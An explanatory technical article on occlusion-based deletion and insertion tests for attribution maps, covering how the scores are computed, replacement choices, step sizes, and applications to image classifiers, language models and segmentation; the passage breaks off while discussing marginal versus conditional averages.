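# Occlusion and deletion tests for attribution maps: how to run them, when the perturbation is a valid intervention, and how to read the scores

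## What an attribution map claims and how occlusion tests it

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "cab" or "Pomeranian". Most classifiers in this field are deep neural networks trained on ImageNet, whose standard training set holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities:

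$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can fall either because the Pomeranian logit fell or because another logit rose. Researchers write $f(x)$ for the output they are studying on a picture $x$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes this output to be the logit, but many experimenters record the probability.

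A large network has millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a picture got a particular score. An attribution map tries to explain the score for one picture and one class. It gives each pixel or region an attribution score meant to express how much that part mattered to $f(x)$, and people usually view it as a heat map laid over the picture. Some methods compute attribution scores from gradients, which measure how $f(x)$ would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others pass the output back through the network layer by layer, or alter the picture and record how $f(x)$ changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, altered pictures with thousands of random masks. In one of their examples, ResNet50, a widely used network, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and they guessed that black sheep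 were scarce in the training data.

The map amounts to a claim that the network's cow score came from those pixels. The claim may be false, and a tidy heat map is poor evidence for it.

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the network's output depends on, and comparing the map with what a person would point to does not test this. In one such comparison, called the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box that a human drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car largely by the road, a map that marks the road is faithful but counts as a miss. A map that covers the car is plausible to people and would score a hit even if the network had made no use of the car.

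A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly in the blank space on its left, where an 8 has ink. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) found in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that their maps gave high scores to some of these blank pixels. When they inverted the high-scoring pixels outside the pen strokes, the network's prediction for the correct digit fell fast. Comparing the map with an outline of the digit would have counted those pixels as errors. A test of the map therefore has to involve the network, and the simplest way to do that is to change the image and run the network again.

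### Sliding a patch across the picture

Zeiler and Fergus (2013; conference version 2014) used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether their classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings.

1. Feed the untouched picture to the network and note the output for the class of interest.
2. Cover a square of pixels in one corner with plain grey, feed the picture in again and note the new output.
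3. Restore the picture, move the square along by a fixed step, and repeat until it has visited the whole picture.
4. Draw a grid with one cell for each position of the square, and colour each cell by the result.

Zeiler and Fergus coloured the cells by the probability that remained, so important places showed up as low values. The more common convention now is to colour by the drop. For a region $R$, that is

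$$a_R(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ replaced})$$

A large positive value means the output for the class fell a lot when the region was occluded. A value near zero means occlusion made little or no difference, and a negative value means the output rose, so the region's content had been lowering it.

Occlusion requires running the network many times, but it doesn't require access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64-by-64-pixel square across a 224-by-224-pixel picture, 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside the frame, it has 21 positions in each direction, so each picture takes 441 runs.

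The original demonstration used three photographs. The first showed a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible. The second showed a car. The output was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest internal feature responded to lettering on the bodywork. The third showed several objects. Its strongest internal feature responded to faces, while the output for "Afghan hound" depended on the dog.

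Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was localising the objects. That is a fair conclusion about these three pictures, but they are weak evidence about the model in general, and the road example shows that whether the model localises the object can depend on the class. The Pomeranian picture also shows why the choice between logit and probability matters. When the face is covered, much of the probability moves to "tennis ball", and the probability map alone cannot show how much of the change came from the dog's logit falling and how much from the ball's logit rising.

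### From making maps to marking them

Occlusion has two uses, which papers do not always keep separate. It can make an attribution map, as in the four steps above. It can also test a map made by another method, such as gradients. For this test, a researcher covers the map's high-scoring regions and checks whether the output falls.

An occlusion map records how much the output changed when each square was covered with grey. That record is accurate, and errors arise only when someone reads more into the numbers. When occlusion is used to score another attribution map, the drop in output becomes the measure of that map's quality, so any flaw in the measure carries over to the score.

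Within about four years, occlusion was adapted to score attribution maps. Zeiler and Fergus had covered one square at a time and then restored it. Bach and colleagues instead changed pixels in the order of their scores on the map and left the changes in place. They coded digit pixels from −1 for white to 1 for black and multiplied the highest-scored pixels by −1 first. The prediction for the right digit collapsed, whereas flipping pixels with scores near zero lowered it only slowly. This method, called pixel flipping, suits digits because nearly every pixel is black or white and so has an obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the idea to colour photographs. They overwrote 9-by-9 blocks with random values, most relevant block first, for 100 steps or about 16% of the picture, and averaged the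 fall in output along the way. Petsiuk and colleagues then proposed the two scores now commonly used. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the output as pixels are removed in the map's order, and lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are restored to a blurred picture, and higher is better. In 2026 Sarpong and Commey called these curves a standard evaluation tool.

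Petsiuk and colleagues scored four attribution maps on ImageNet, including one made by occluding the image with a sliding patch. The occlusion map came last on both scores and on both networks. On ResNet50 its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.142, against 0.108 for their own method. This may seem surprising, since the map and the deletion test both work by removing parts of the image. The coarse 64-pixel square could be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the map records the effect of removing one region while everything else stays, whereas the deletion test removes regions cumulatively.

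### Two regions that work together

How much that difference matters depends on how the network combines its evidence. Suppose only two regions of a picture, A and B, affect the output. Let $a$ be 1 if A is visible and 0 if it is covered, and define $b$ the same way for B. Three toy models all output 1 on the full picture and 0 with both regions covered.

| How the model combines A and B | Drop when only A is covered | Drop when only B is covered | Drop when both are covered |
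|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, $f = (a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Redundant, $f = \max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint, $f = a \times b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The redundant model could be a goldfish detector given an image of two goldfish, either of which is enough for an output of 1. Covering one fish at a time leaves the output at 1, so the occlusion map shows zero over both fish, the same value it gives to empty water, even though the output depends only on the fish.

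The joint model could be a detector for horse-drawn carts that outputs 1 only when it detects both a horse and a cart. Covering either region drops the output from 1 to 0, so each region gets a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2 even though the output was only 1. Each score is correct in the sense that the region was necessary, but it would be wrong to conclude that the horse produced the output by itself, since the horse without the cart gives 0.

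The separate drops add up to the drop for the pair only in the additive case. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes the general point in terms of the comparisons a method makes. Occlusion scores each region from a single comparison, between the whole picture and the picture without that region, so it neglects interactions. Using a single comparison per region also keeps the number of runs low. Testing every pair of positions in the 441-position example would take 97,020 runs, and testing every subset is infeasible.

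Some methods average over many combinations of regions instead. The Shapley value, introduced in game theory in 1953, averages what a region adds over all the orders in which the regions could appear. In the goldfish case, whichever fish comes first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. In the cart case, the first region adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again averages 0.5. This fixes the blank map, but the two models now have identical maps even though one needs only one of its regions and the other needs both.

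Another option is to use random masks, as Petsiuk and colleagues do, and score each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. If every region has an even chance of being visible, each goldfish scores 1 against 0.75 for an irrelevant patch of water, and the horse and the cart score 0.5 each against 0.25 for the background. The important regions score higher than the rest of the image in both cases. But a list with one number per region can't show whether either region is enough or both are needed, so a reader has to cover combinations of regions to find out.

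Redundancy also affects how maps score. Suppose a map ranks one goldfish first and the other last. It gets nearly the worst possible deletion score, because the output stays at 1 until the last fish is removed, but nearly the best possible insertion score, because restoring the first fish brings the output straight up to 1. Which score to prefer depends on whether the reader wants the map to identify every region the network could have used or just enough of the image to secure the output.

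### Removing a region means replacing it

A network needs a value for every pixel, so covering a region means putting other values in its place. These values are the replacement, which papers also call the baseline, the reference or the imputer. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and Zhou and colleagues slid a patch of random pixels instead, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Covert and colleagues list zeros, default values, blur and content from a generative model among the options. The choice affects what gets hidden. Bach and colleagues noted that a grey box will mask a flower but will hardly mask a grey road or the fur of a koala.

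A picture with a grey square on it is also unusual. Nearly all possible settings of the pixels look like static, and natural photographs occupy a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. Inputs in that part are on-manifold, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product model. If A and B always appear together in real data, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, but occlusion evaluates the model at both. The two drops of 1 in the bottom row of the table would then depend on the model's off-manifold behaviour.

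A related term, out-of-distribution, describes inputs that are unlike the data the model was trained on, by some stated measure. A natural photograph from a different collection may be out-of-distribution for a particular network, while a picture with grey squares need not be if the network was trained on such pictures. The terms are used loosely, though. Samek and colleagues took a network trained on one set of scene photographs, ran it on a second set, and described the second set as lying outside the data manifold. On those pictures, the gradient-based maps ordered the regions worse than chance.

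In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and is written do(X = x). Pasting a grey square onto a photograph is an intervention on the pixels it covers, because it sets their values regardless of what was in front of the camera. Searching an archive for photographs in which the dog's face happens to be hidden would be observation, and it could give a different answer because those photographs will differ in other ways too.

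Any occlusion result raises two questions. The first is whether the perturbation is valid. The output may have dropped because the network lost the evidence in the region, or because it reacted to the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas as a balloon. The second question is what the score means. Their deletion scores of 0.108 and 0.142 rank two maps under one choice of replacement, one removal order per map and one way of reading the output. Further argument is needed to show that the map with 0.108 also describes the network more accurately.

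## Running a deletion test and an insertion test

Scores like 0.108 and 0.142 come from the deletion and insertion tests, and Petsiuk and colleagues give pseudocode for both in their appendix. Each test takes a network, an image, an attribution map for that image and the number $N$ of pixels to change per step.

### The two procedures, step by step

Deletion starts from the whole picture and empties it:

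1. Run the network on the untouched picture and store the output as $h_0$.
2. Find the $N$ highest-scored pixels that are still in place and set them to zero.
3. Run the network on the altered picture and store the output as $h_1$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, leaving earlier removals in place, until the whole picture is zero. This gives $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on up to $h_n$.
5. Plot each $h_i$ against $i/n$, the fraction of the picture removed, and compute the area under the curve.

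Insertion starts from a blurred copy and fills it in:

1. Blur a copy of the picture, run the network on the copy and store the output as $h_0$.
2. Find the $N$ highest-scored pixels that are still blurred and overwrite them with the original pixels.
3. Run the network on the copy and store the output as $h_1$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy matches the original.
5. Compute the area under the curve as before.

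The pseudocode asks for the area without fixing a formula. Most people use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

The printed version has two oddities that can affect the scores. The insertion listing sets $h_0$ to the output on the original picture, but the curve should start with the output on the blurred copy. Following the listing literally adds at most $1/(2n)$ to the area. The amount is the same for every map of the picture, so their ranking doesn't change. The deletion loop stops once every pixel is zero. If the lowest-ranked pixels were zero to begin with, the loop ends early, and dividing by $n$ stretches the shortened curve over the full axis. Using a fixed number of steps avoids this.

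The procedure uses the map only in step 2, and only to rank the regions. A map that scores two regions 100 and 1 gets the same result as a map that scores them 2 and 1, so neither test can check whether the sizes of the scores are right. The documentation of Xplique, a toolkit for such tests, also mentions this limit.

### Four regions by hand

As an example, suppose a linear model has four input regions instead of pixels. The regions have values (4, 1, 3, 2), and the model multiplies them by weights (2, 5, 1, 0) and adds the results, so $f = 8 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 16$. Map P ranks the regions 1, 2, 3, 4, and map Q ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Both tests use zero as the replacement value and change one region per step.

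| Test and map | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area after dividing by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, P | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Deletion, Q | 16 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Insertion, P | 0 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 0.703 |
| Insertion, Q | 0 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 0.672 |

Dividing the values on P's deletion curve by 16 gives 1, 0.5, 0.1875, 0 and 0. The four strips under the curve are each a quarter wide and have average heights of 0.75, 0.344, 0.094 and 0, so the area is 0.297.

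P wins both tests, as it should, because it ranks the regions by what they contribute to the sum. The margin is small because the maps disagree about only one pair. The worst possible order, 4, 3, 2, 1, gets a deletion score of 0.703, and the average over all 24 orders is exactly 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also plot the curves against a random ordering, which is the easiest reference point to add on a real network, where nobody knows the best and worst possible scores.

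P's deletion and insertion scores add up to 1, and so do Q's. Because the model is additive, the amount deletion has removed at each step equals the amount insertion has restored, so the insertion test adds no information. With a network that combines its regions in other ways, the two tests can favor different maps, as they did in the example with two goldfish. The result also depends on using zeros as the replacement value, and a different replacement can put Q ahead of P on this same model.

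Some researchers remove the lowest-scored regions first. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, use the common abbreviations MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). With P, LeRF gives 16, 16, 13, 8, 0, which is P's insertion curve in reverse and so has the same area. The term "deletion score" can refer to either order. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it for removing the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better there.

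*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) combines both directions by subtracting the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area, so a random order scores about zero. On the four regions, P would score 0.406 and Q 0.344.

### Which output to follow

Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability, while *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) record the logit. The argument for the logit is that a probability near 1 barely changes as deletion removes evidence. With two classes, cutting the leading class's logit margin from 10 to 5 lowers its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and cutting the margin from 5 to 0 lowers it to 0.5. The probability also depends on the logits of rival classes, as with the Pomeranian and the ball.

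However, the classifier's decision rests on the probability. If a grey patch lowers every logit by 5, the logit curve falls steeply but the probabilities don't change. Logits can also be negative and may not reach zero on an empty picture, so dividing by the starting output is unsafe. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) rescales the output so that the whole picture scores 1 and the fully emptied one scores 0, which would work for logits or probabilities. The curve can still rise above 1 if masking raises the output.

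Both tests also require choosing which class's probability to track. Petsiuk and colleagues track the class that the network predicts, while *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) tracks the true class. The choice matters only for pictures that the network gets wrong. The true class may then start with a probability of 0.02, which leaves little room for it to fall during deletion. The predicted class is the better default, because the map is meant to explain what the network did. *What Pixels Are Enough?* avoids the issue by testing only correctly classified pictures, but this leaves out the mistakes, which are often the cases people most want explained.

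Whichever class is scored, the code must choose it before the first removal and keep it the same throughout the test. InterpretDL, another toolkit, uses the model's top class for the intact image. Code that recomputed the top class at every step could switch from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball" halfway through and record a high output for the wrong class.

Brunke and colleagues point out that the usual scores ignore where the curve starts. A picture with a starting probability of 0.4 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.9. Dividing by the starting output, as *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) does for images of rock grains, puts both on the same scale. This cannot change which of two maps scores better on a single picture, but it can change which scores better on average, because without it pictures with high starting probabilities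 count for more. Comparisons between networks also need a correction of this kind, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a normalised area.

### How much to remove at a time

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. Brunke and colleagues remove them one at a time, which takes more than 50,000 runs of the network for one curve. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses 224 steps of 224 pixels each. According to *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, the official RISE code changes 1% of the pixels (502) at each step. InterpretDL defaults to 20 steps and Xplique to 10.

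Coarser steps require fewer model runs, but they change the scores and can hide differences between maps. Removing two of the four regions at a time raises the deletion score to 0.344 for P and 0.406 for Q. Both maps rank the same three regions highest, so removing three in the first step takes the output from 16 to 0 for both, and the test no longer distinguishes them. Scores from tests with different step counts are therefore not comparable.

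Even steps of 1% become too coarse as images get larger. In a billion-pixel image, each step covers ten million pixels, equal to a square more than 3,000 pixels on a side, and the decisive detail may be much smaller than that. If so, a map that ranks the detail first would get the same curve as a map that ranks it somewhere in the top 1%. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* replaces the even steps with a logarithmic axis, on which the interval from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the one from 1% to 10%.

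The test doesn't have to perturb the whole input. Xplique's documentation suggests stopping early because the order of unimportant features may not matter. *What Pixels Are Enough?* stops at 90%. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* stops after perturbing 20% of the input and divides the area by 0.20 to keep it on the usual scale.

A step can also remove patches. The study of rock grains cuts each image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It ranks them by their mean attribution score and removes them in 20 groups, so each curve takes 21 runs. Ranking by the sum would favour large superpixels merely because they hold more pixels. The groups hold about the same number of superpixels but differ in area, so the horizontal axis shows the fraction of superpixels removed.

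Deleting single pixels preserves all the detail in a map, but it changes the image very differently depending on the map's texture. Deleting by a smooth map removes solid regions, while deleting by a speckled gradient map removes scattered dots. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently when they make their own maps, because slight scattered changes can shift the model's output in ways that have little to do with the image's content. Their deletion test still has this problem when it scores a speckled map from another method. Deleting patches instead reduces the problem but blurs every map to the size of the patch.

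### Negative scores and ties

Many methods give negative scores to regions that lower the output, and the ranking depends on whether the experimenter keeps the sign. If the last weight in the four-region model changes from 0 to −2, the contributions become 8, 5, 3 and −4, and $f = 12$. A map that reports exactly these contributions ranks region 4 last by signed score. Deleting the regions in that order gives outputs of 12, 4, −1, −4, 0 and an area of 0.104 after dividing by 12. Ranking the same map by absolute value puts region 4 before region 3, which changes the outputs to 12, 4, −1, 3, 0 and the area to 0.25.

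Xplique's documentation accordingly advises against taking absolute values before either test, and Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* warns that doing so can distort the evaluation. Practice varies, however. When a map has separate colour channels, InterpretDL takes their absolute values and sums them. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* ranks by magnitude or by signed score, depending on the method's output. Ranking by magnitude is reasonable for methods that report only how sensitive the output is to a pixel, because their maps don't show whether the pixel raises or lowers the output. For other methods, the signed order matches what the deletion test measures.

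Many attribution methods set all negative scores to zero, which leaves a large part of the picture tied. A sorting routine then removes the tied pixels in whatever order it stores them, often row by row from the top, and so tests an order that doesn't come from the map. InterpretDL uses thresholds, so it handles tied pixels together. But it removes only pixels strictly above the threshold, so it never removes pixels tied at the lowest score. If 60% of a map is zero, 60% of the picture stays visible to the end of the deletion run.

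The fairest way to handle tied pixels is to shuffle them several times and average the scores. For a map that ties regions 2 and 3 in the original example, this gives 0.3125, halfway between P and Q. Removing both regions together and drawing a straight line across the double-width step also gives 0.3125, but the two methods agree exactly only because this model is additive.

### Grey for deletion, blur for insertion

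Brunke and colleagues explain that the "zero" in the pseudocode means zero after preprocessing, which subtracts an average colour from the picture before the network receives it. A removed pixel therefore takes on that average colour rather than black. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which uses the same implementation, describes the colour as grey.

Petsiuk and colleagues used grey for deletion and blur for insertion. Deletion is meant to make the classifier fail as quickly as possible, and blurring a small region does little towards that, because a good classifier can usually recover the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse pattern that survives the blur. In insertion, the first pixels returned to a plain canvas form a sharp-edged shape, and the classifier may respond to that shape, for example by classifying an oval as a balloon. A blurred canvas lacks most of the fine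 detail but doesn't create hard edges around the returning pixels. They also report that the blurred canvas gave higher insertion scores for every method.

The last point doesn't justify the choice, because a test on which every method scores higher is easier but may not be better at separating good maps from bad ones. The concern about shapes also applies to deletion, since a grey hole in a photograph has equally sharp edges. The two tests also differ in what replaces the missing pixels as well as in direction, so either difference could explain why a map does well on one and badly on the other.

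The blur also has to be strong enough. Brunke and colleagues found that standard deviations of 3 and 5 pixels, both in use at the time, could leave the probability of the target class far above zero. The insertion curve then starts high, which adds area to every map's score regardless of the map's quality. They used 10 pixels, which brought the output close to zero.

### How RISE makes its maps

RISE averages the network's output over random masks. With $K$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_K$, each holding a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for every pixel $\lambda$, the score is

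$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{K\cdot\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x\odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda)$$

Here $x\odot M_k$ is the picture multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility. To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues fill a 7-by-7 grid with random zeros and ones in equal proportion, enlarge it smoothly to 256 by 256, and crop a 224-by-224 window at a random offset. Enlarging a small grid smoothly avoids sharp edges and cuts the number of possible patterns from $2^{50176}$ to $2^{49}$, before counting the offsets, so a few thousand masks give a usable estimate.

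RISE multiplies the preprocessed picture by a mask, which sets the hidden parts to zero, just as the deletion test does to removed pixels. In the original four-region model, with every region visible half the time, RISE gives region 1 its own 8 plus half of the remaining 8, which is 12. The other regions score 10.5, 9.5 and 8. This ranking matches map P, which has the best possible deletion score under zero replacement. RISE finds it by measuring nearly what the test measures: how the output changes when parts of the input are set to zero. A map made with another replacement, or from gradients, measures something different, but the test still scores it with the same zero replacement as RISE.

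Because RISE shares a replacement with the deletion test, a win for RISE on that test is weaker evidence than a win for a method that doesn't share it. The shared replacement doesn't make the RISE map wrong or guarantee it a good score. On one picture of a flamingo, Brunke and colleagues found that the RISE map did better in a most-relevant-first test with a blurred replacement than with the grey used to produce the map.

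Brunke and colleagues also tested whether RISE's random masks produce a stable map. They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the number Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same network. The three maps agreed to within a threshold, set partly by eye, on only 389 pictures. One of the failures was a picture of several goldfish, and the redundant model from earlier explains why. Suppose there are five fish and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. With half the picture visible, a fish pixel scores 1 and an irrelevant patch of water scores $1-0.5^5=0.97$, a gap that sampling noise can easily hide. With a tenth of the picture visible, the fish pixel still scores 1 but the water scores $1-0.9^5=0.41$. When Brunke and colleagues lowered the visible share to a tenth, the goldfish map converged.

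### The ImageNet results of 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on the ImageNet validation set with two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, explaining the top predicted class of each image. They used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16. They compared their method with the sliding patch, Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by gradients, and LIME, which hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the responses.

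| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion (lower is better) | VGG16 insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, but the margins vary a lot. On VGG16, the deletion scores of RISE and LIME differ by 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs with fresh masks. The table gives no spread for the other methods and none across pictures, so RISE's lead there could be due to chance. On both networks, RISE's lead on insertion is far larger than the spread from its masks. LIME and the sliding patch also cover parts of the picture, so masking alone can't explain that lead.

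Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but all four deletion scores are better on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier, is therefore true only of insertion. A less confident network would produce this pattern with equally good maps, because its lower probabilities reduce the area under both curves, and a low area is good in the deletion test but bad in the insertion test.

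### Object detectors, text and segmentation

Both tests work on any model as long as there is a single number to track. An object detector returns many boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) change only the score, which measures how closely the best-matching box on the altered picture resembles the original detection. The score is the overlap of the two boxes multiplied by the similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector provides it, by its confidence that the box contains an object.

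In text, the units are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. A toolkit from for-sight-ai also lets the user delete whole words or sentences. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attribution maps for Llama and Mistral, two families of language models that generate one token at a time. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. Huang and Chan changed 5% of the tokens per step for 20 steps and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. Flips should come early in deletion and disappear early in insertion, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good, which is the reverse of the convention for pictures.

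A prompt also contains formatting tokens. Huang and Chan end each Llama prompt with the markers that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model may not reply with a label, and an answer in the wrong format would make the count inaccurate.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged over three datasets, Value Zeroing had the best deletion score, 0.286, against 0.231 for random attribution scores. Value Zeroing sets the internal representation of one token at a time to zero and measures the effect, so it has the same sort of advantage as RISE. Huang and Chan suggest that it should in theory be the upper bound if the test tracked probabilities. That would hold if the effects of tokens added up, but with redundant words the method would fail as the occlusion map did with two goldfish.

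Their film-review results on Llama also show why it is useful to run both tests, because someone who ran only the deletion test would have rejected the maps from two gradient-based methods, Saliency and Integrated Gradients. These maps scored 0.168 and 0.169 on deletion, slightly worse than the 0.177 for random scores. On insertion, where lower is better here, they scored 0.136 and 0.128, clearly better than the 0.172 for random scores.

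Most of Huang and Chan's paper concerns a softer test that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and zeroes the rest, then measures how far the model's predictions have moved. In the existing version of this test, methods with generally high scores kept more of the text. On the film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and Value Zeroing kept 8, so random scores came out ahead of most real methods at preserving the prediction. Huang and Chan raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed target $\pi$:

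$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. When the amount of text was held equal, random scores fell to last place on average at preserving the prediction for both models. But most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained.

Segmentation models label every pixel of a picture, so an attribution map has to explain a region of the output. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) score that region by the average probability of the target class inside the object's outline. They make one removal instead of tracing a curve. They replace the 20% of pixels inside the outline with the highest attribution with a mean value, then divide the fall in the region's score by its starting value to get the target deletion drop. Doing the same with the top 20%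 of pixels outside the outline gives the off-target deletion drop. If the region's score starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.20 after the removal inside and to 0.72 after the removal outside, the drops are 0.75 and 0.10.

Sakib and colleagues treat a large off-target drop as leakage and count it against the map. That rule would penalise the faithful map in the example of the car on the road. The two deletions also remove unequal areas when the object is small. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, deleting 20% of the object removes 2% of the picture, while deleting 20% of the area outside it removes 18%.

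Sakib and colleagues compared four methods on two datasets. The method with the best target drop masks the cells of a grid and measures the fall in the same region score, so it is another case of a map that shares its procedure with the test. Their own method, which blends that map with a gradient map, beat the plain gradient map in all 17 sets of runs. Reinserting the same top 20% of target pixels into a mean-value image ranked the methods differently and favoured broad maps, so they do not rank methods by insertion alone.

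Dividing by the starting score can inflate off-target results. With one of the three networks, a gradient method's off-target result averaged about 2.57 in absolute value. A score cannot fall by more than its whole value, so no drop can exceed 1. The average therefore means that on some pictures the region's score more than tripled when pixels outside the region were removed. Sakib and colleagues attribute the result to that network. But their target is the true class, so the starting score may have been close to zero on pictures where the network missed the object, and dividing by it would turn a small rise into a very large one.

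## What a perturbation of the input is an intervention on

Suppose a researcher pastes a grey square over the Pomeranian's face and the "Pomeranian" logit falls from 12 to 5. Whether the grey square is a valid intervention depends on which system the researcher wants to learn about, and papers often leave that open. There are three candidates:

- the trained network, meaning the fixed function that turns pixel values into logits;
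- the world that produced the picture, including the dog, the camera and the person who chose the label;
- a stand-in for the network, such as a surrogate (a simple model fitted to imitate the network's outputs, like the linear model in LIME) or a probe (a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activations).

The grey square changes the trained network's input, so the fall of 7 measures how that network responds to the change. The square does not affect the actual dog. To learn how a stand-in for the network responds, the researcher would have to run it on the same altered picture, and the result could be different. A copy of the network retrained on masked pictures is also a stand-in, because its weights have changed.

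### The network as a set of equations

A trained network's code specifies its causal structure, so nobody has to infer it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation that computes each one from its direct causes. One equation computes the activations $H_1$ of a hidden layer from the input $X$, another computes the activations $H_2$ of the next layer from $H_1$, and the last computes the output $Y$ from $H_2$. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. For example, setting a neuron in $H_2$ to zero replaces that neuron's equation with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The network contains no randomness, so the same input and intervention always give the same output.

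*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) builds a causal model of occlusion, with one binary variable per pixel for visible or occluded and an output variable that records whether the classification stays the same as for the full picture. The pixel variables do not cause one another, because they describe the mask, and hiding one pixel doesn't hide the next. That would be an odd assumption about colours in a photograph, since neighbouring pixels tend to match.

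We can also run a network on the same picture with and without the grey square, and the difference between the two outputs is the square's effect for that picture. Medical researchers can't make this comparison for a single patient, because the patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody observes both outcomes.

### True features and algorithm inputs

A network's inputs are normally copies of an object's features, so the two are easy to confuse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, gave them separate symbols. The true features $\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_n$ are properties of the object, and the inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the numbers the algorithm receives. In ordinary use $X_j=\tilde X_j$, because a camera or a clerk copies each feature to its input. An experimenter can replace some of the inputs with other values without changing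 the object's features.

Janzing and colleagues used this distinction to settle a dispute about averages. Many attribution methods, including those based on Shapley values, keep a set $T$ of inputs at the values $x_T$ and average the output over the remaining inputs, $X_{\bar T}$. There are two ways to do this:

- The marginal average, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})]$, draws the remaining inputs from their natural joint distribution and ignores $x_T$.
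- The conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\mid X_T=x_T]$, draws them only from cases in which the kept inputs have the values $x_T$.

If $T$ is the dog's face, the marginal average fills the rest of the image with the corresponding parts of randomly chosen photographs. The conditional average uses only photographs that contain this face, and most of those also contain a dog's body.

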